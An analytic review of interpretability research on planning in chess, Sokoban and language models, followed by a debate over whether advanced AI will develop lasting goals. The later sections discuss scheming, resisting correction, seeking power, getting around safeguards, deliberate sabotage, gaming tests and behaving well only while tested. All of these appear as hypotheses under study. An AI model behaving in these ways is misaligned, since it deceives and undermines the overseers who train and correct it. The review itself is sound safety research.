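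The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. A classifier could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and blocking the attention head still made the correct move less likely. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead.

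When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activity in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of change raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, but made it fail some puzzles it had solved before.

Leela's network contains both a rule of playing safe, which is sensible in most positions, and a mechanism that looks ahead, so we can't predict from the look-ahead mechanism alone which of the two will decide a given move. The training objective doesn't explain why playing safe overrides the look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The network learns to match the results of a search, and when the researchers ran that search on these puzzles, it gave the winning move an average weight of 93.1%. They suggest that the network learned a preference that suited its training games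 and applied it to rare positions where it fails.

### Finding paths in Sokoban

Evidence of search is stronger in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The networks learned by trial and error, without a built-in world model or search procedure. They run their three layers three times before each move and carry memory from one move to the next.

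In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that, for each square, one of these networks represents the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Together, these signals form a plan for the whole board. The researchers then built levels with a short and a long route, and changed the signals to favour the long one.

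| Change to the plan | Took the long route | Took the long route after random changes of similar strength |
|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover changes in each of the three layers. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five moves before acting, its plans improved during the wait. The network's ability to solve more levels by waiting developed during training together with its representation of the plan. This link makes it less likely that the signals merely record a decision made by another mechanism.

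Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning method in a network of the same design:

1. The network marks the first few squares of possible paths near boxes and targets.
2. Its connections extend these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative signals, which travel back along a path and remove dead ends.
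4. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

When the researchers erased what the network had stored about paths from earlier moves, its success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory in its other channels lowered the rate by only 10.5%. The network had fewer of those channels, but erasing an equal number of path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%. Making the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong enabled the network, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level.

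Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, the kind of learned planner that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. It has all three parts of goal-directed structure: represented targets, a process that builds and compares paths, and at least part of a world model, since its connections encode where each push leads. Its path values also differ slightly from its training reward. The reward subtracted 0.1 points for every move, but the path signals do not record length. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one.

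### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Signals for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the signal for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They also inserted signals for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

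Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model plans in this sense only if its representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Predicting the word from the model's activity is not enough to show planning, because that would also be easy with a model that always writes the same word and has no plan.

The first test covered plans that reach only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the signals for the coming noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them where the models had failed made it more likely.

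Couplets gave weaker results. Changing the signals for the rhyme at the end of the first line often made the larger models use the new rhyme. But the words they wrote before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. So these models met the first condition but showed little sign of meeting the second.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Changing the signals at the last word of the first line or at the line break changed both the rhyme and the words before it. They then removed the first line and the final word, and had each model complete the rest. The models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have been leading toward it.

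Changing a model's internal signals at the last word of the first line doesn't by itself show planning, because a model that improvises also uses that word when it needs a rhyme. Changes at the line break are more informative, but in Maar and colleagues' experiments they had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared activity at the last word of a couplet's first line with activity at the line break, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. Replacing its activity there with activity from a different couplet produced the other couplet's rhyme in up to 63% of cases. The same replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where replacing the activity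 at the last word of the first line worked well. These two models seem to look up the required sound when they produce the rhyme, which would make a separate stored plan largely unnecessary.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that several small open models choose the rhyme as they write it. Changes at the line break did not affect the rhyme across 8,640 generated lines. The paper suggests that planning at the line break begins somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemma-3-27B plans at the line break and the much larger Llama model does not.

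### Arithmetic, Othello and orbits

A short general rule is enough for addition, but language models may not use one. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that networks can do arithmetic with a large collection of heuristics, as Sandmann and colleagues note. That year, Kantamneni and Tegmark described a more uniform mechanism, in which language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation. This resembles the trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks.

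Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two mechanisms to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses something like a memorised table to find that the final digits, 6 and 9, give a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

The table is also used outside explicit arithmetic problems. The same feature was active in a list of astronomical measurements, where an observation that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. A rule of thumb can therefore be useful in many settings. The accounts of addition may also overlap, since a rotation that repeats every ten numbers keeps track of the final digit. None of these accounts involves search, because the model does not compare possible actions.

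Networks trained on the board game Othello show that rules of thumb can also produce an accurate world model. Researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves and found that it represented the state of the board, even though it had never been shown the board. Changing this representation changed the moves it predicted. A 2024 analysis concluded that the network works out the state of the board largely through many separate rules, each of which applies to a small part of the board, rather than through one compact procedure.

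In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained on planetary orbits had learned the law of gravity. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law. This suggests that it had learned rules for continuing orbits rather than the law of gravity. But this evidence comes from the network's outputs, which may not reveal its internal structure. The Manhattan network, for example, made errors that hid an accurate internal map.

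### Are language models tables of shallow circuits?

In March 2026, a contributor to an online forum asked why language models had become so capable without behaving like relentless optimisers. The proposed answer was that a model resembles a giant table of circuits that each perform only a few steps in sequence. In this account, superposition lets the model store an enormous number of circuits, which can also build on one another's results.

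On this view, a quick and shallow process selects which circuit to use. The contributor thought this matched how language models tackle hard problems, often trying one strategy after another and making little use of the details of a failed attempt. This is an observation about behaviour, and the contributor offered no measurements of the circuits.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished essay, makes the related claim that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. The essay also allows for success at rare tasks that a model can break into common ones. Without a measure of similarity, this is hard to refute. Even if true, this claim about behaviour would not identify the mechanism, because a planner can also fail at unfamiliar tasks that its world model does not cover.

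The forum debate was partly about how much information a model can carry from one word to the next. A token may convey only about 10 bits, which is enough to pick one of about 1,000 equally likely options but not to describe a detailed plan. Other contributors replied that a model can also use attention to read its internal states at earlier positions, which hold far more information. The signal for "rabbit" at the line break is an example, because the model used the planned word before writing it.

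Through this channel, later positions can use a decision reached in layer 40 only from layer 41 onward. A chain of internal steps in a 100-layer model therefore cannot be longer than 100 layers, however many words it spans. Each written token starts a new chain from the first layer, so with 1,000 tokens, a computation could in principle pass through 100,000 layers in sequence. Each new chain has to begin from what the model has written, although its later layers can still read earlier internal states.

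Written reasoning therefore weakens the argument that shallow circuits prevent planning. One contributor pointed out that even simple logic gates can form any program when combined. Another compared language models to people, who also produce individual thoughts with quick, imperfect mechanisms and connect those thoughts into longer reasoning. The contributor who had proposed the table accepted that long written reasoning might make the whole argument moot.

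### Strategies in written reasoning

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) examines how models use written reasoning as a problem grows. The task is like finding which two switches control a lamp. The model knows the rule, for instance that both switches must be on, and receives a list of trials showing the position of every switch and whether the lamp was lit. It can test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and cross off the pairs that each one rules out. Testing pairs requires less memory because the model has to keep track of only one pair at a time.

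They gave 3,000 such problems to two DeepSeek models and two Qwen3 models. The models mostly tested pairs one by one when there were three switches (3 pairs), but crossed off pairs much more often when there were 16 (120 pairs). When the rule was XOR (exactly one of the two switches must be on) or its opposite, the DeepSeek models crossed off pairs less often than for other rules, and the Qwen models almost never did.

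Hu and colleagues say the exception occurs because XOR trials rule out fewer pairs. This is true of the most informative trials but not of the average trial. Suppose 8 of the 16 switches are on and every pair is equally likely to be the right one.

| Rule | Pairs left if the lamp is lit | Pairs left if it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches on | 28 | 92 | 77 |
| Exactly one switch on (XOR) | 64 | 56 | 60 |

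On average, an XOR trial rules out more pairs of switches than a trial where both switches must be on, but the remaining pairs are harder to track. If both switches must be on and the lamp is lit, the model can discard every switch that is off. An XOR trial rules out only combinations, never a single switch, so the model has to keep a long list of pairs. The models' choices are therefore more consistent with a limit on memory than with a difference in how much information the trials provide.

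Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from *inference-time scaling*, or letting a model write more before it answers. They point out that the models changed strategy without any explicit penalty for writing more. But a change of strategy doesn't prove that the models used resources well. That would require evidence that the chosen strategy took fewer tokens than the other on the same problems, or that models switched earlier when they had fewer tokens available. Models may also have learned from human solutions to use different strategies for small and large problems.

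Problem size and the number of trials also explained only a modest part of the variation in strategy (pseudo-*R*² = 0.16). Another language model classified the strategies, and its classifications matched human judgements 86% of the time.

Written reasoning can be misleading too. Maar and colleagues cite research in which models nudged toward a wrong answer often wrote reasoning to justify it. In the switch task, though, writing out the reasoning clearly helped produce the answers. When DeepSeek V3 had to answer immediately, its accuracy fell rapidly as the number of switches increased. With written reasoning it did much better, although it still struggled with XOR. DeepSeek R1, which had further training in reasoning, remained almost perfect on every rule.

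### Which resources could explain the differences?

The networks with the clearest signs of planning differ from the others in several ways at once.

| System | Computation in sequence | Range of tasks | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | 9 layers per move, with memory between moves | One game | Search for paths from both ends |
| Leela network | 15 layers per move, with no memory between moves | One game | Look-ahead, sometimes overridden by a preference for safety |
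| Language models writing couplets | One pass through the layers per token, with access to earlier internal states | Very broad | Early choice of rhyme in some models |
| Language models with written reasoning | Many passes, linked by written tokens | Very broad | Explicit testing and elimination of hypotheses |

The Sokoban network may plan because it can repeat steps. It extends a path by reusing the same connections, which fits the argument that search is more compact in a system that can run a loop. However, Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in networks that do not repeat their layers before a move, including a ResNet, which has no recurrent memory. Repetition may make planning easier, but it does not seem necessary.

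Depth could matter more for a network like Leela's, which has to do all its computation in a single pass. Sandmann and colleagues found that the moves the network favoured after layer 10 had a playing strength of only 1,082 rating points, compared with 2,268 for the full network. Most of the improvement came in the last few layers. But they tested a deep network stopped early, and a network trained with fewer layers might learn to do the same work in them.

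The effect of breadth is less straightforward. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, a greater variety of situations favours search. Sokoban fits this well because its levels differ, but the same way of finding paths works in each. Language models face far more variety, yet Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for completing a rhyme. They suggest that a model learns to plan for a task if it has enough capacity and the task is common and important enough in training. The number of tasks may therefore matter less than whether one procedure works for many of them.

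Training methods differ as well. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a language model in ordinary training always receives the correct previous word, even if it would have written the wrong one, so it never has to continue a sentence it planned badly. The Sokoban network, by contrast, has to continue from whatever position a bad push creates. The Leela network learned from examples produced by a search program, and may have developed look-ahead because it was learning to imitate search.

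Most of these comparisons do not isolate the effect of any one resource. Researchers chose chess puzzles and poems because they were likely to reveal planning, while addition doesn't require planning. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B differ in design and training data as well as size. The Qwen-3 models are a better comparison because they come from one family, but nobody varied their depth, width and data separately.

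The experiments on Sokoban networks come closest to a controlled test. Bush and colleagues varied the number of times a network repeats its layers and found evidence of planning both with no extra repetitions and with more than three. A similar experiment could vary the number of different training levels while keeping the network and the number of training steps the same. If the results for in-context learning carry over, a network trained on few enough levels should memorise their solutions and have little need to search.

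## Do limited resources support the argument that advanced AI will pursue goals?

The Sokoban network plans toward targets that each new level sets for it. Arguments about the danger of advanced AI usually concern goals that last longer. A system that wanted the same thing in every situation might resist correction or seek power in order to get it. One argument that such systems are likely starts from limited resources:

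1. Advanced AI systems will succeed at many kinds of long task.
2. They cannot store an answer for every situation that these tasks involve.
3. They will therefore search for good actions, using a world model.
4. Search requires a represented target.
5. That target will stay the same across situations.

### Long tasks and stored answers

For some kinds of task, the first premise is already true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Each task is a single piece of work in which later steps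 depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is not a 1,000-hour task under the definition in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in task length.

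The evidence is weaker for "many kinds" of task, because METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them good enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee.

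The second premise holds for any complete table of answers. Suppose a 27-hour task involves one choice a minute, each between two options. That makes 1,620 choices and more than 10⁴⁸⁷ possible sequences, far too many to store in any memory. But a system without a complete table does not have to search. It can act without comparing plans by combining rules of thumb, such as "if a test fails, read the error message" and "if the message names a missing file, look for it". Just 1,000 such rules, applied ten in a row, can produce 10³⁰ different sequences.

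### From search to a lasting goal

A shortage of memory is therefore not enough to support the third premise. The theorems about world models show what information capable agents must have, but not that they use it to search. Search requires fewer resources only when situations are varied enough and the system has enough time. Researchers have found clear examples of search in some networks but not in others.

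Long tasks make search more valuable when mistakes are hard to undo, as in Sokoban. In programming, an agent can often write a fix, run the tests and try something else if they fail, instead of predicting whether the fix will work. This takes many attempts but needs much less of a world model. The planning may also happen partly outside the network. To test a model, METR combines it with a *scaffold*, a program that gives the model tools and manages its interaction with them. A scaffold that prompts the model to propose several plans and rate them performs a search, even if the network does not.

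The fourth premise is close to true by definition, since search has to choose by some criterion. But that criterion can differ from what we would call success. *Goal-directedness*, an online essay on how to tell whether a system has goals, describes a simple chess program that scores positions by comparing the number of pieces on each side. Such a program may win many games, but it searches for positions that give it an advantage in pieces.

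The fifth premise does not follow from efficiency. Suppose a system has to achieve 1,000 different goals in the same environment, and a planner, including its world model, takes 5,000 bits. A separate planner for each goal would take 5 million bits in total, while a single planner that reads its goal from an instruction might take about 5,500. This is a good reason to reuse the world model and search process, but the saving depends on being able to change the goal. Navigation software works this way, with a new destination for every trip.

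A planner with a lasting goal of its own could also follow the 1,000 instructions, if it concluded each time that obeying served that goal. But it would still need the part that reads instructions, and it would also have to store its own goal, perhaps in another 20 bits, and work out each time why obeying was useful. The planner that takes its goal from the instruction is smaller and faster. Christiano used similar reasoning when he suspected that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a daemon.

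However, efficiency can favour a lasting target when the training tasks have something in common. Suppose almost every task rewards code that passes automatic tests, and that working this out from each instruction takes 100 steps of computation. Storing "make the tests pass" takes perhaps 20 bits and saves a million steps over 10,000 tasks. A system that stored it might still try to pass tests when the instruction called for something else, much as the default network of Moskovitz and colleagues headed for the usual destination. Whether a target lasts therefore depends on what the training tasks share, so it cannot be predicted from the system's memory and speed alone.

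A planner also has to keep the same target throughout a task, which may now last 27 hours. It can do so with written notes and drop the target afterwards. Keeping a target for that long can still cause harm, for example if the planner gets around a safeguard to finish the job. But arguments about AI systems that wait years before acting depend on a goal that outlasts the task.

### Does simplicity favour unwanted goals?

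Another argument that AI will develop lasting goals relies on the tendency of training to find simple solutions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined it in a 2023 report on *scheming*, in which an AI performs well during training in order to gain power later. An AI that performs well because it wants what training rewards needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because most such goals give it a reason to perform well until it has more power. If training tends to produce simple goals, it can therefore produce the simplest of a huge number of schemers' goals, which is probably simpler than the one the developers intended.

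The possible saving is small. If a network's world model contains a million concepts that could serve as goals, specifying one of them takes at most about 20 bits. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, so about six parameters could store this. Carlsmith himself thought the savings were probably small and might be outweighed by the extra reasoning a schemer must do.

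The effect of a 20-bit difference in program length depends on how heavily training penalises length. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for small transformers, a program of *K* bits has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−*K*^*β*). A program that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times as likely if *β* = 1, but only 0.02% more likely if *β* = 0.5 and the programs are about a billion bits long. The formula fitted their networks only when *β* was below 1, which counts against a large effect, but nobody has measured *β* for a large language model.

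Carlsmith gave more weight to a related *counting argument*: far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer. He did not think we could calculate a probability just by counting goals. His preferred, looser version is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still perform well, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a specific reason to think that training avoids them. He put the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems capable of it.

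In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks never generalise. For example, the task of adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113 has 12,769 possible inputs. If training covers 30% of them, each of the other 8,938 answers could be any of 113 numbers, so 113⁸⁹³⁸ functions fit the training data. Only one of these functions is correct for every input, yet networks can learn it. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting arguments provide no evidence for scheming, and put the chance that it emerges spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

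Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisers, objected that they should have counted settings of a network's parameters, because those are what training selects. A simple function corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one, because it leaves more of the parameters free to take any value. With 1,000 bits of parameters, a general rule that uses 100 of them leaves 2⁹⁰⁰ possible settings, while a table that uses 900 leaves only 2¹⁰⁰. Counting settings therefore implies that training is more likely to find the rule than the table, which matches what happens in practice. This defends counting as a method, but it doesn't establish the conclusion about scheming, because nobody knows whether a schemer takes up fewer bits than an honest system of the same ability.

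Belrose and Pope also rejected the idea that a network has a "goal slot", a separate place where training could write one goal or another. In their view, a goal is a way of summarising a system's behaviour. If so, there is no separate goal for training to shorten, and both the simplicity argument and the counting argument fail.

The evidence from trained networks partly supports each side. Researchers changed the Sokoban network's behavior by altering its planned route for a box, and the Manhattan network's by removing its goal compass, so some networks have something like a goal slot. But the contents of that slot change with each puzzle or trip, whereas a simplicity argument for lasting goals needs a slot that training fills once. The planners found so far are closer to the planner that takes its goal from an instruction.

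### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If an AI system pursued the wrong goal, we might expect its mistakes to point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the errors of language models are. They had each model answer the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

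Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance.

For example, suppose a coding agent has to write a program that passes a certain test. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the target is 1. If the agent fails half the time, its average result is 0.5. The squared bias is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, and the variance is also 0.25, because every result is 0.5 away from the average. The total error is 0.5, and half of it comes from variance.

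| Result on one test | Average | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues scored coding tasks in this way and used a related probability-based formula for multiple-choice questions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software and questions about AI risk. On all of these, the models made less consistent errors on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

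Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors were much less consistent in the group with more reasoning. But instructing the models to reason for longer made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign of confusion, whereas a larger reasoning budget may let a model correct itself.

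Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent as those of smaller models or less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger transformers got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to keep following it over many steps. However, every training example came from a program with a single fixed target, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would develop a lasting target if their training examples had no fixed target.

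They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that consistent errors could come to dominate as a system improves if developers train it on a badly chosen objective. Their tasks had clear correct answers, so they did not test this case.

The results are relevant to the fifth premise, but they provide little evidence about internal structure, and Hägele and colleagues did not look for the mechanisms that produced them. A planner can make inconsistent errors if it samples its candidate plans at random or if another mechanism sometimes overrides it, as the preference for safe play overrides look-ahead in the Leela network. If an agent deliberately sabotaged one run in ten, chosen at random, 90% of its error on the test in the table would come from variance. An agent that pursued one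 goal by several means could also give very different answers.

Consistent errors don't show that a system has a goal either. METR reports that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, about a sixth of its total error was variance and the rest was bias. The simplest explanation for that bias is that some of the tasks were too hard for the agent.

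Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model moves through a vast space of possible states as it generates text, and only a vanishingly small share of the systems that could do this optimise a fixed objective. This is another counting argument, and it has the weakness that Belrose and Pope pointed out. Correct addition is also a vanishingly small share of the functions that fit the training data, but training finds it. Whether a model steadily pursues a target depends on whether training rewards doing so, and training on long tasks may.

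Newer models have surpassed the ones in these experiments. If a task consists of one-minute steps that must all go right, a 50% success rate allows about one failure in every 87 steps over an hour, but only one in about 2,300 over 27 hours. Current models must therefore make far fewer mistakes per step or correct more of them. Correction reduces variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. But a model can fail less often while its remaining failures are just as inconsistent, so the experiments would have to be repeated on current models to show which kind of error dominates on day-long tasks.

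### What does the wasp want?

Limited resources also make it hard to tell which goal a system has. Suppose a wasp flies into a trap baited with sugar water and drowns. We would normally say that it wanted the sugar. But as *Goal-directedness* points out, "it wants to be in the trap" predicts where the wasp ends up more accurately, so a method that scores explanations by their accuracy and simplicity may give that explanation a higher score. By the same method, a weak chess player who loses most games seems to be trying to lose.

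The essay's remedy is to include the system's limits in the explanation. The wasp wants sugar and doesn't know how traps work. The chess player wants to win but can examine only a few positions per move. Limits on perception matter too. Suppose sweet berries are worth 2 points and poisonous ones −100 to an animal that cannot tell them apart. If one bush in twenty is poisonous, a berry is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1 points on average. The animal should avoid all of them, although an observer who can see the difference might conclude that it dislikes sweet food.

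This remedy brings back the problem that critics found in resource-rational analysis, because we can fit almost any goal to almost any behaviour if we have enough freedom to choose the limits. A losing chess player could want to win and be bad at chess, or want to lose and be good at it. We can test which is true by changing the limit. Given more time to think, the player should win more often if they want to win, and lose more often if they want to lose. Similarly, we could put the sugar outside the trap and see where the wasp goes.

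*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) develops this idea into a general test. The tester chooses a goal and an environment, changes one of the system's own limits, and checks whether the system still does as well as its new limits allow. For example, a rule for choosing chess moves may be excellent for a program that looks five moves ahead but poor for one that can look fifty moves ahead. To pass the test after such an upgrade, the program must switch to a better rule. Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system is committed to the goal if and only if it passes, and that its commitment is stronger the more kinds of hardship it can adapt to.

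Fleig-Goldstein counts a misleading prompt as a change in a language model's limits, because it changes the material the model has to work with. GPT-3 would often agree when a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, while GPT-4 kept giving the right answer. He takes this difference as a sign of a limited commitment to rational norms. But GPT-4 may have stored the sum more firmly, or have learned a rule against accepting false corrections, and neither requires a change of strategy. A better test would vary how much a model can write before it answers, for instance in the problem of the switches and the lamp.

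Passing the test does not prove that a system plans. With only one more rule, the program that measures how fast items arrive and then picks either a rule of thumb or a slow search could also measure its own speed and adapt well to a faster machine. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this kind of limitation because he defines strategies by behaviour and wants a test that works without reading a system's internal states.

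The test also doesn't show that a goal lasts. Since the tester chooses the goal, a planner that takes its goals from instructions could pass the test for the goal of winning at chess one day and for the goal of losing the next. To find a persistent goal, an experimenter would have to vary the instructions as well as the resource limits, and look for an outcome that the system keeps producing regardless of its instructions. Even then, a schemer of the kind Carlsmith describes would have a reason to follow every instruction while it thought someone was testing it. Detecting its goal would probably require looking inside the system, as researchers did with the Sokoban network.
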